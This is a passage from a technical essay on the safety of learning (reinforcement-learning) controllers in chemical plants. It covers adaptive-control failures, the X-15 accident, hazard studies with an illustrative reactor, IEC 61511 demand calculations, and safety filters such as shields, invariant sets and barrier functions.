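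Their experiments also suggest that a cautious policy is not always the best starting point. They compared cautious policies, which avoided situations where the model's predictions were uncertain, with optimistic ones, which sought high predicted rewards. After online training on the original task, the cautious policies scored 86 on average and the optimistic ones 57. On the altered tasks, the cautious policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. If a plant has fouled or had its catalyst changed since the data were collected, its controller faces an altered task, and a policy that started cautious may adapt badly.

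### Learning from bad instruments

Suppose the imaginary reactor's thermometer now sticks at 80 °C for four hours. A fixed policy would hold the valve at its normal 50%, which is risky if conditions change. A learning controller would also receive 240 records showing a perfect temperature whatever the valve position. Because coolant costs money, the position that uses the least coolant would score best. If each update closes 1% of the gap between the old estimate and this false one, 240 updates close 91% of it, and the controller moves the valve toward its 20% limit. An alarm on the same thermometer would not sound, but the trip has its own sensor, so the likely result is a demand on the trip.

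Replacing a faulty thermometer immediately corrects the behavior of a controller with a fixed policy. A controller that learns online may have trained on the wrong readings, and the resulting errors persist until it has trained on enough good data. The bad records may also stay in its buffer. Someone has to delete them and restore the weights from before the fault, which requires knowing when the fault began.

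A valve at its limit causes a subtler error. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the controller commands a valve to open from 50% to 95%, but it stops at 80%. If the record contains the commanded position instead of the actual one, the algorithm attributes the effect of a 30-point move to a 45-point move, and its estimate of the valve's effect falls from 1 °C per point to 0.67. When the water cools, the controller's corrections are 50% too large. Engineers can largely prevent this by recording the measured position and suspending updates while the valve is at its limit.

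### What adaptive control had already found

Control engineers met many of these problems decades ago. Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, dates from the 1950s, and Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace its development. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, changed a parameter $\theta$ according to

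$$\dot\theta=-k\,e\,\nabla_\theta e$$

where $e$ is the gap between the plant's output and the desired one. This is gradient descent, much like the updates above. It soon turned out to be capable of instability, especially with a long enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. The kinship with newer methods is close enough that Sutton and colleagues called a 1992 paper *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*.

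The best-known trap needs only one variable. For this example alone, let the imaginary reactor's controller move the valve every 20 minutes, and let $e_t$ be the departure from 80 °C. If the valve stays in its normal position, a fraction 0.37 of any departure is left after 20 minutes. The controller has to estimate this fraction, and its estimate is $\hat a$. It chooses the valve position that should bring the next departure to exactly zero. But the cooling water is warm today and adds 1 °C every interval, which its model leaves out. What really happens is

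$$e_{t+1}=(0.37-\hat a_t)\,e_t+1$$

The controller expected zero, so $e_{t+1}$ is also its prediction error, and the gradient rule, with a small step size of 0.01, is

$$\hat a_{t+1}=\hat a_t+0.01\,e_t\,e_{t+1}$$

If the estimate starts at the correct value of 0.37, it rises above that value because the departure stays at 1 °C and the product $e_t e_{t+1}$ is positive every time.

| Time since the start | Estimate $\hat a$ | Steady departure | Share of a sudden jolt passed on to the next interval |
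|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.0 °C | 0 |
| 2.2 shifts | 0.87 | 0.67 °C | −0.5 |
| 4.5 shifts | 1.17 | 0.56 °C | −0.8 |
| 6.5 shifts | 1.37 | 0.50 °C | −1.0 |

Operators would see the temperature getting steadily closer to its target while the loop became less able to correct a sudden disturbance. At the start, a sudden 5 °C rise is gone by the next reading. After six and a half shifts, the same rise leaves the reactor 5.5 °C too hot, then 4.5 °C too cold, 4.4 °C too hot and 1.4 °C too cold. These swings make the product negative and pull the estimate down to 0.86 within an hour. The oscillation then dies down, and the estimate starts to drift again. Without the disturbance, the estimate would have drifted past 1.37, beyond which even the smallest deviation grows by itself. Engineers call this pattern of long quiet periods and sudden oscillation "bursting".

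The drift occurs because steady running cannot separate the two unknowns, the fraction and the warm water. Letting the controller estimate both would not help while every reading is the same, because many pairs of values would explain the data equally well. To tell them apart, the data have to vary enough over every stretch of time, a condition called persistent excitation. With $\varphi_t=(e_t,1)$, it requires some $\beta>0$ and some window length $N$ such that, for every starting time,

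$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}\varphi_k\varphi_k^{\top}\succeq\beta I$$

If $e_t$ never changes, the matrix on the left has a determinant of zero and no such $\beta$ exists. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) explains that persistent excitation is enough to drive the parameter errors to zero in most adaptive controllers, but that nonlinear systems have no simple test for which input signals will provide it. Engineers typically use signals with many frequencies. In a plant, such signals amount to exploration noise, and a reactor held at 80 °C provides almost no excitation.

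Even a parameter rule with a proof of stability can fail if the plant is slightly more complicated than the proof assumed. Rohrs and colleagues showed this in 1982. Their standard counterexample is a simple lag, which the controller's model includes, combined with a much faster response, which it omits:

$$G(s)=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

At 16.1 radians per second, the lags of the two parts add up to half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency arrives with the wrong sign. A small, regular disturbance slowly pushed the adjustable gains up until the loop became unstable. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that neither gradient rules nor the stability-based rules that succeeded them proved reliable under disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Brian Anderson's review *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005) treats the MIT rule, bursting and the Rohrs counterexample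 together, as failures that theorists eventually explained.

Engineers responded by changing the update rule. A dead zone makes the controller ignore small errors, so a threshold of 1.2 °C would have prevented the drift in the reactor's estimate. Leakage pulls the estimate back towards a trusted value. If it removes 1% of the distance to 0.37 at each step, the estimate settles at 0.83, which is wrong but leaves the loop stable. Projection keeps the estimate within a chosen range, so a ceiling of 1.0 would stop the drift there. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) notes that such changes keep the parameters bounded but don't guarantee convergence to the true values without persistent excitation. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) keeps the update rule but freezes the parameters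 once recent vibration falls below a threshold, which is sensible because a system that barely vibrates provides little new information.

Annaswamy and Fradkov compare these modified rules to regularisation in machine learning, and Tang and Berseth's penalty on changed outputs is similar to leakage. Projection is harder to apply to a neural network because, although an engineer can say which values of $\hat a$ are safe on the imaginary reactor, nobody can do the same for 65,000 network weights.

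### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967 the rocket plane X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, and NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the loss as the only fatal aerospace accident involving such a system. Engineers had good reason to want an adaptive system, because a control surface that had no effect at the top of a flight could have a strong effect lower down. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System*, the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from essentially zero to about 1,900 pounds per square foot. The same report lists actuator rate limits, which constrain a controller much as a valve at its stop does, among the problems met in development.

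In NASA's timeline, Adams reported that the aircraft felt "squirrelly" at 10:33:39 and that he was in a spin at 10:34:01. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a self-sustaining oscillation, which NASA says drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26° a second. The oscillation began 36 seconds after Adams first reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin, but it may well have prevented a recovery.

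The accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and screening of pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* later examined how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics together might have led to the instability and the crash. The adaptive controller failed during an emergency, in conditions far from normal flight, when the pilot most needed it, and that timing is a concern for plants.

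### The crew that takes over

Operators learn how a controller normally behaves. An operator on the imaginary reactor knows that the valve usually sits at 52% on a warm afternoon and takes 54% as a sign that something has changed. After four days off, that operator returns to a controller that may have updated itself 5,760 times. If the valve now sits at 50%, the cause could be a more economical policy, cooler water or a faulty instrument. Worse, an update can hide a problem. If it lowers the valve's usual position by as much as fouling in the cooler has raised it, the operator sees the familiar 52% and concludes that nothing is wrong.

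Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained under identical conditions can earn similar scores and still behave differently, because of chance differences in their starting weights or the order of their data. A plant that retrained its controller twice from the same records could therefore get two controllers that feel different to the crew. Their method reduced the differences between runs by about a factor of 100 across 18 simulated control tasks, with no loss of performance. It makes the policy more random wherever two value networks disagree, so on a live plant, greater consistency would come with more probing.

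A simpler measure is to change the acting policy less often. In the Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues let one network learn continuously while a separate copy chose the actions. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit of churn for exploration. At one update a minute, 1,000 updates take nearly 17 hours. The result may not carry over from games, but if it did, the reactor could run one policy for a whole 12-hour shift and switch only at handover, with little harm to its learning.

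The outgoing crew could then pass on a short comparison of the old and new policies at a few temperatures, including some the reactor has not reached for months. For the one-weight policy, the comparison would show the valve opening half a point less at 81 °C and 5 points less at 90 °C. The night crew can ignore the change at 81 °C, but they need to know about the one at 90 °C before the alarm sounds.

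## Recording exploration and learning as deviations in a hazard study

If a HAZOP team reviewed the imaginary reactor with an ordinary controller, its worksheet would have a row for "less coolant flow" that listed "controller failure" as one of the causes. An exploring controller, or one whose policy has changed since the review, can produce the same deviation without failing. If the team leaves the row as it is, nobody will estimate how often a controller that is working correctly will close the valve.

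### Causes that are not failures

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that software usually causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a plant where that behaviour is unsafe. She traces most such losses to requirements that rest on wrong assumptions or omit some state of the plant. A probing move made 4 °C below the alarm fits this description, because the algorithm works as intended but its requirements don't include a rule against probing when the margin is thin.

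Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a catalyst change, and the ethylbenzene unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, the protection system closed the route to the flare, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas. No physical control failed until the reactor burst. Earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Within weeks, a learning controller could likewise come to differ from the version that was reviewed.

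Leveson accepts that HAZOP covers more than broken parts because it starts from deviations. But she reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant in which an experienced HAZOP team generated 436 actions and still missed the hazard of a valve not being closed, which had contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which also knew nothing of the fire, found the problem using STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), with less than half the people and time. This was a single plant, and Leveson invented STPA, so the result is a weak reason to abandon HAZOP but a better one to borrow STPA's questions. For each command, and without presupposing a fault, analysts ask when it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long.

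### Published analyses of systems that learn

Few hazard analyses of learning controllers have been published, and none of those discussed here covers an operating chemical, water or energy plant. Companies rarely publish their hazard studies, so unpublished analyses of such plants may exist. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Most concerned cars, ships or robots, and none concerned a process plant. All but two modelled only the finished system in operation and left out data collection and training, which are part of operation when a controller learns online.

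Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, study a toy water heater, the nearest case to a process controller. They separate the part of a system that runs the process from the part that changes it, and treat both as possible sources of hazard. The heater's software picks controller settings from an approved list to suit current conditions. For one hazard, excessive temperature, they found 8 unsafe control actions, 12 scenarios that could lead to them and 15 mitigations. In one unsafe action, the software detects a change in inflow too late and picks settings for the wrong conditions.

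The imaginary reactor's controller would be harder to analyse, because each update creates a policy that was not listed in advance. Diemert and Weber put such systems in their most demanding class, in which someone or something has to judge whether each change is safe while the system runs. Analysts must also consider a fallback that acts late or not at all. Diemert and Weber did not test whether other analysts would reach the same results, or whether the method finds more than ordinary STPA does.

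In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) analysed a reinforcement-learning policy for a simulated delivery drone by varying the conditions until it failed. The drone passed an obstacle in all 20 runs in still air, in 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 metres per second and in 55% at 9 metres per second. They judged it safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems generous, because even 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, and in still air the drone sometimes came closer to the obstacle than its rules allowed. The method would suit a reactor simulator, but they analysed a policy that does not change in use and left online adaptation to future work.

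HAZOP itself has had one adaptation of this kind, known as HILLS. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) gave the old guidewords new meanings, so that "less" can mean too little training data and "part of" can mean an incomplete setting. They analysed the camera system of an underwater vehicle but, for lack of space, left out the reinforcement learning that plans its movements. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) reviews work with the opposite purpose, using AI to help people conduct the HAZOP study.

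### Ten entries for the illustrative reactor

The entries below are original proposals for the invented reactor, and their thresholds are illustrative. A few entries have partial precedents. Diemert and Weber's list of causes includes late or wrong data and a stored set of options that no longer matches the approved one. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, has required the risk assessment to consider start-up and maintenance since its first edition, IEC (2003).

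| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less coolant flow with the reactor already at 86 °C | Controller explores without regard to the alarm margin | If the valve stays at 20%, alarm in 3 minutes and trip in 13 | Exploration stops above 83 °C; trip | Simulated runs from 83 to 90 °C; log of temperature at every probing move |
| More coolant flow during start-up | Controller explores before the reaction is established | Unreacted feed builds up and may react all at once | No exploration until the reactor has held 80 °C for an hour; feed stops if the reactor is too cold | Start-up test with no probing moves |
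| Less coolant flow while the trip is bypassed | Controller receives no signal that the trip is out of service | No automatic shutdown if the temperature climbs | Bypass switch also disables exploration | Test of the switch before each bypass |
| Less pressure in a shared cooling main | Two reactors open their valves to explore at the same time | Other equipment runs short of coolant | Only one unit at a time has permission to probe | Flow test with both valves 80% open; logs without overlaps |
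| Probing move lasts too long | Software freezes just after moving the valve | From 80 °C, alarm in 8 minutes and trip in 22 | Separate timer returns the valve to 50%; trip | Test that halts the controller during a move |
| Less coolant flow, worsening over hours | Controller learns from a thermometer stuck at 80 °C | Valve drifts towards 20% and the alarm stays silent | Updates stop if the thermometer and the trip's sensor disagree; trip | Test with a false reading; rehearsal of restoring earlier weights |
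| Policy other than the reviewed version | Online updates accumulate | At 90 °C the valve opens 5 points less than the team assumed | Return to the reviewed version if any test temperature shows a gap above 2 points | Comparison for every version that enters service |
| Learning on when it should be off | Engineer forgets to end a trial | Policy changes with nobody watching | Permission to learn expires at the end of each shift | Identical weights at the start and end of a shift with learning off |
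| Restart loads an older policy | Backup predates a catalyst change | Controller misjudges the reactor's response | Controller accepts only the currently approved file; otherwise a PID loop takes over | Restart test, including a switch to the standby computer |
| Restart loads a newer policy | Training computer overwrites the approved file | An unreviewed policy runs the reactor | Training computer cannot write to the controller | Failed attempt to load an unapproved file |

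A software freeze is an ordinary fault, but exploration can change its consequences. A fixed policy that freezes near normal conditions leaves the valve close to 50%, where the reactor may run safely for some time. An exploring controller can freeze just after a random move and leave the valve at 20%.

The evidence column also needs the rate at which probing leads to a demand. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1 a year, an engineer needs about 30 simulated years without a demand, or nearly 16 million valve decisions. That is feasible, since Senczyszyn and colleagues trained their drone for 20 million steps. But the result applies to only one policy, and only if the simulator is accurate. A controller that updates every minute would have replaced that policy long before the simulation ended.

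### Has the study already assumed the worst?

An experienced HAZOP leader might object that none of these entries is needed, because teams already assume the controller can drive its valve fully open or fully closed. In a podcast, Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes the standard case, in which a control loop fails, its valve closes, and the closure starts a hazardous event. The reactor's trip has to handle a valve stuck at 20%, whatever the cause.

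The objection is largely right about severity. No probing move can close the valve beyond its 20% stop, and a trip that can handle a sustained closure at the worst moment can also handle a brief one. The entries can keep the explosion size from the original study, but they need new estimates of how often the valve closes, what state the plant is in when it does, and what else happens at the same time.

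**Frequency.** Suppose that pump failures, stuck valves and everything else place 0.1 demands a year on the trip, and that the trip fails to act on one demand in a hundred. With $D$ for the demand rate and PFD for the probability of failure on demand, the usual estimate of the hazard rate is

$$H\approx D\times \text{PFD}=0.1\times0.01=0.001\text{ a year.}$$

Suppose exploration pushes the reactor past its alarm 20 times a year. If operators miss one alarm in ten, which is HSE's figure, and every missed alarm ends in a demand, exploration adds two demands a year. The estimate becomes $2.1\times0.01=0.021$ events a year, or one in 48 years instead of one in 1,000, but the worst consequence is unchanged.

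The demand rate is now also above the limit for the usual calculation. As Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out, IEC 61511 counts a safety function as low-demand only up to one demand a year. Above that rate, simple multiplication increasingly overstates the risk, because a hazardous event cannot happen more often than the trip fails. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a better formula for a simple trip:

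$$H=\lambda\left(1-e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which the trip fails dangerously and $T$ is the time between tests. If staff test the trip once a year, a PFD of 0.01 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.02 a year.

| Demands a year | Simple product (events a year) | King's formula (events a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 2.1 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
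| 12 | 0.120 | 0.020 |

The corrected figure for 2.1 demands is still 13 times the original risk. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal calls the one-a-year boundary technically wrong and argues that test frequency should decide the mode. Lundteigen and colleagues describe an older rule that did use test frequency and put the boundary at two demands per test interval. The reactor, with 2.1 demands between yearly tests, would be just over that boundary too.

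Returning to 0.001 events a year by improving the trip would be expensive, and exploring less would be cheaper. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and the reactor's trip is at the top edge of SIL 1. Using the simple product of demand rate and PFD, the trip would need a PFD of 0.00048, which is SIL 3. Staff could achieve that through testing alone if they tested the trip about every 17 days, but Lundteigen and colleagues warn that very frequent testing wears out the equipment. If the designers instead specify a failure rate, as the standard permits for high-demand functions, they need SIL 2. At that level a high-demand function must keep working after one hardware fault, so a trip with a single sensor and a single valve would not qualify.

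Some trips in the process industries are high-demand. King collected figures on 273 safety functions and found eight high-demand ones, including a flare drum trip that operators expected to face about 22 demands a year. He shows that treating that trip as low-demand leads designers to buy a better one than they need. A study team has to know the demand rate before it can choose a calculation, and it will underestimate that rate if the row lists only "controller failure".

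**Timing.** If the valve closes to 20% with the reactor at 80 °C, operators have about 14 minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the reactor starts at 86 °C, the alarm comes after three minutes and the trip less than ten minutes later, and the extra heat from the warmer reaction would shorten that further. Training slides from IPA, Japan's information technology promotion agency, include an STPA example on a chemical reactor in which wrong timing and wrong duration have their own columns for the command to close the water valve.

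Bypasses matter even more. If maintenance staff bypass the trip for eight hours a month, it is out of service for 1.1% of the year. With two extra demands a year, spread at random, an average of 0.022 a year would occur while the trip is bypassed, which is as much risk as the simple product gave for all the demands together. A contact on the bypass switch that turns exploration off would remove nearly all of this extra risk.

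Hazard study teams usually leave out two independent failures at once because they are so unlikely. If two control loops each fail once in ten years and each failure lasts an hour, the failures overlap about once in 440,000 years. But if the controllers of two reactors each decide once a minute and make 1% of their decisions at random, both will act at random in the same minute about once a week, which is too often to leave out. Because the overlap is brief, it threatens the pressure in a shared main more than the temperature of either reactor.

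### How much credit the safeguards deserve

Most of the safeguards in the table are software, and much of it would probably run on the same computer as the learning controller. IEC 61511 limits how far a study team may rely on such software. The rules below come from the 2016 edition, as Marszal explains them, with differences from the 2003 text noted where they matter.

Clause 8.2.2, like HSE, does not allow a claim of less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for the ordinary control system. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year and apply it to every loop. Marszal thinks the figure is pessimistic for hardware but accepts it, partly because engineers can often alter ordinary control loops without a formal change review. The limit stops analysts from assuming too low a failure rate, but it doesn't show that 0.1 a year is right for a controller that is working properly and disturbs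 the plant on purpose. In the worked example, such a controller causes demands at 20 times that rate.

Protective functions in the ordinary control system, such as an alarm or an automatic cutback, can be credited separately. In a separate Kenexis episode, Marszal reads out the rule that each may reduce the estimated risk by a factor of at most 10. The 2003 edition set the limit at "below 10". The team may count only one such function if the control system started the event, and at most two otherwise.

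Marszal explains the rule through loop failures, but its wording refers to the control system as the source of the demand, so it also fits a demand caused by a probing move. If the team takes credit for the operator's response to the 90 °C alarm, it has used the one credit the rule permits. It then can't take credit for a safety filter on the same control system, however useful the filter is in practice, unless the reactor's designers build the filter to the full requirements of IEC 61511.

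Even the single credit requires independence, and an alarm that uses the controller's own thermometer isn't independent. Marszal's rule of thumb is to give each function its own sensor, input and output cards and final device, and to share at most the central processor. A standby computer doesn't count as independent either, because a hidden fault in the main computer may never trigger the switch to the standby. With a learning controller, a standby that copies the latest policy also copies any faults in it.

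The trip needs even more separation, because the 2003 edition requires an ordinary control system to be separate enough that it cannot compromise the trip. The safeguard that compares the controller's thermometer with the trip's sensor therefore needs a one-way connection that lets the learning software read the trip's temperature but not write anything back.

### Counting what actually happens

IEC also requires plants to compare the real demand rate with the one assumed in the risk assessment. If the assumed rate of 0.1 a year were correct, the probability of two or more demands in the same year would be about 0.5%, so the team should recheck its figures after a second demand. Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses and upsets after the study, to find scenarios that the team overlooked.

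It is better not to wait for demands, though, because each one relies on the trip working. In the worked example, alarms caused by exploration are ten times as common as the demands they lead to, and about five such alarms would occur in the first three months. For each alarm, the plant's records should include the policy version, the part of every recent valve move that came from exploration, and any bypass in force. An engineer can then replay the event in a simulator with the exploration removed. If the temperature stays below 90 °C, the engineer records exploration as a cause. A second replay, with the reviewed version in place of the current policy, shows whether the updates caused the alarm.

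## Filters that block or correct unsafe actions

A safety filter checks a proposed action before it is carried out, using a calculation similar to replaying an alarm in a simulator after a reactor has overheated. In a hypothetical reactor, for example, the control policy proposes a valve position once a minute. The filter predicts the resulting temperature and compares it with a limit. It then either sends the position to the valve or replaces it with a safer one.

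### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest filters make no predictions and need no model of the plant. A clamp keeps commands within a fixed range, such as the reactor's 20% to 80%. A rate limit caps how far the valve can move between decisions. Each takes a line or two of code and is easy for a reviewer to check.

Both, however, check each move separately. Suppose the reactor has a rate limit of 3 points a minute and the policy closes the valve by 3 points every minute for ten minutes. Every move is allowed, and so is the valve's final position of 20%. If the valve stays there, the temperature passes the 90 °C alarm about 13 minutes after the first move and reaches the 100 °C trip after about 27. With a single 30-point stroke, it would reach them after 8 and 22 minutes, so the rate limit delays each by about five minutes.

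A tighter clamp helps only if conditions stay the same. If each point of valve opening lowers the reactor temperature by 1 °C, a lower stop at 41% would keep the reactor below 90 °C on a normal day. If warm cooling water adds 6 °C, the reactor could reach 95 °C with the same stop. An engineer could move the stop to 47% to allow for warm water, but the controller could then close the valve by only 3 points on normal days.

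### Shields

A better test is whether the controller could still recover after the proposed move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, a simulated hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, as much as 6 litres can enter before it may close the valve again, which could fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

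To compute the shield, they treat control as a game between the controller and its surroundings. A game state $g$ combines what the model says about the tank with what the safety rules need to remember, such as how long the valve has been open. The surroundings supply an observation $l$, the controller answers with an action $a$, and the game moves to $\delta(g,l,a)$. The standard solution starts from the set $F$ of safe states and repeatedly deletes any state in which some observation leaves the controller without a good answer:

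$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\ \forall l\ \exists a\ \ \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\}$$

When no more states drop out, the controller can stay safe forever from any state in the remaining set $W$. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead back into it:

$$\lambda(g,l)=\{a:\ \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

The tank's game has 602 states, and a desktop computer built the shield in less than a second. Building a shield for a larger plant is harder, because twenty measurements with ten bands each would give $10^{20}$ combinations.

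A shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a fixed policy that was never designed for a shield. In the tank simulation, shielded controllers found an optimal policy much sooner than unshielded ones.

### States that look safe and aren't

As early as 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, had a name for states like the tank at 94 litres with the valve newly open. They call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee to avoid damage from there. Their example was a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but too much makes the combustion chamber hum. With fuel $f$ between 0 and 1, the humming $h$ follows

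$$h_{t+1}=\max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \tfrac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 0.8, the turbine earns a reward of 3.2, nearly three times what the best policy earns on average. It is already doomed. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step, the humming keeps growing and crosses the damage threshold at the seventh.

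Hans and colleagues paired exploration with a backup policy, which can be the plant's existing controller if that is safe. Before each exploratory action, a "safety function" estimates the worst reward that would follow if the backup policy then took over. Exploration spreads gradually from a known safe area. In two simulated trials, it covered much of the safely reachable space without damage. It covered less when the backup policy had been learned from a short demonstration, because that policy was less safe and the safety function ruled out more actions.

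A control-invariant set leaves out all such doomed states. From any state $x$ in the set $R$, some permitted action $u$ keeps the plant in the set:

$$x\in R\ \Rightarrow\ \exists u\in U:\ f(x,u)\in R$$

The shield's $W$ is a set of this kind for a game with finitely many states. If disturbances $w$ from a known range $W_d$ also act on the plant, the set has to be robust, meaning that a single choice of $u$ must work for all of them:

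$$x\in R_r\ \Rightarrow\ \exists u\in U\ \forall w\in W_d:\ f(x,u,w)\in R_r$$

### A supervised reactor in simulation

Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to a simulated stirred-tank reactor with a heat-releasing reaction. Every 6 seconds the controller sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K, and the reactor has to stay between 345 and 355 K. They computed the largest control-invariant set in advance, and it includes every permitted reactor temperature but only some of the permitted reactant concentrations.

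The reactor equations show why the concentration matters so much. At 350 K, the middle of the reactor's temperature range, with 0.9 moles of reactant per litre, the reaction heats the mixture by about 188 K a minute, while the coldest permitted coolant can lower the temperature by only about 136 K a minute. The temperature passes 355 K in roughly five seconds, before the controller makes its next decision. The initial temperature reading would not have warned an operator of this.

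Bo and colleagues first trained the policy offline with PPO, over 10,000 simulated runs of 200 steps (20 minutes of reactor time each). Every run began inside the invariant set. The reward was 10,000 for each step that stayed inside the set and -1,000 for each step that left it. After an action that led outside, the simulation returned to the previous state so that the policy could try again.

Twenty policies trained this way, each tested on 10,000 runs with no filter, left the set in 8.42% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0.02% to 13.90% between policies, although all had the same training set-up. Policies trained without knowledge of the set left it in 34.30% of runs, and still in 14.58% after five times as much training.

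During operation, a Safety Supervisor checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the reactor. It predicts the next state and allows the action if that state lies in the safe set. Otherwise, it withholds the action, updates the policy with the predicted failure and asks for another proposal from the same state. After a preset number of failed attempts, it uses a known safe action from a backup table.

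With the Supervisor in place, one fairly typical policy stayed in the set for all 10,000 runs. When Bo and colleagues tested the retrained policy without the Supervisor, its failure rate had fallen from 7.91% to 0.02%.

The proof of safety assumes that the policy can retry without limit. In the version that allows for disturbances, a 6-second interval leaves time for only about two updates, so in practice the guarantee depends on the backup table. Retraining also complicates a hazard study because it changes the policy just when the reactor is near the edge of the set. A plant could set the number of retries to zero, which would leave a filter, a good backup table and a fixed policy.

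To test the method under uncertainty, they added disturbances of up to 0.1 moles per litre and 2 K, and replaced the set with a smaller, robust one. Offline training alone now gave a failure rate of 6.41%. The Supervisor also had to find the disturbance that would do most harm. For a set with flat sides, $R_r=\{x: Ax\le b\}$, it solves

$$J^*=\max_{w\in W_d}\ \max_i\ \big(A f(x_k,u_k,w)-b\big)_i$$

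and passes the action only if $J^*\le 0$. Again the reactor stayed in the set for all 10,000 runs. When the Supervisor checked only the undisturbed prediction, 28 runs failed. That is about one failure every five days of reactor time, although the runs started from points all over the set and were therefore harsher than normal operation. Each worst-case calculation took about 0.2 seconds, and each policy update needed ten of them.

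These are strong results, but the test disturbances came from the same range assumed in the Supervisor's design. The tests confirm that the mathematics works if that range is right, but a plant would still have to establish the range. Performance also suffered somewhat. The most profitable steady state was at 354.98 K, just under the limit, and the policies trained for profit settled far from it.

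### Barrier functions

A simple invariant-set filter does nothing until the next step would leave the set, and then it corrects hard. A control barrier function allows earlier and gentler correction. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, so it measures the remaining margin. The filter limits how fast that margin can shrink, and otherwise stays as close as it can to the policy's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$:

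$$\min_{u\in U}\ (u-u_{\text{des}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-s)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<s\le 1$$

If the constraint is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind.

On the imaginary reactor, the margin could be the distance to the alarm, $h=90-T$. With the simple 20-minute lag and no disturbance, the filter would allow these valve positions:

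| Temperature | Lowest opening allowed, $s=1$ | Lowest opening allowed, $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 20% (the valve's own limit) | 30% |
| 86 °C | 20% (the valve's own limit) | 36% |
| 89 °C | 21% | 39% |
| 90 °C | 40% | 40% |

Setting $s$ to 1 gives the plain set check, which barely interferes before 89 °C. With $s$ at 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most 10% a minute. (At about 0.05 the rule turns into a fixed clamp at 40%.)

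A plant can respect the barrier and still run poorly. If a policy always outputs 20% to save coolant, the filter with $s=0.1$ lets the margin fall below 1 °C within 22 minutes, and the reactor then stays just under its alarm indefinitely. A filter can also prevent a controller from reaching a target it would have reached without the filter. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises the unwanted resting points, endless cycles and unbounded trajectories that can result.

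Finding a valid barrier function for a plant with many interacting limits is difficult. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, derive one directly from a control-invariant set $\Omega$, for linear systems with convex limits:

$$h(x)=1-\gamma_\Omega(x)$$

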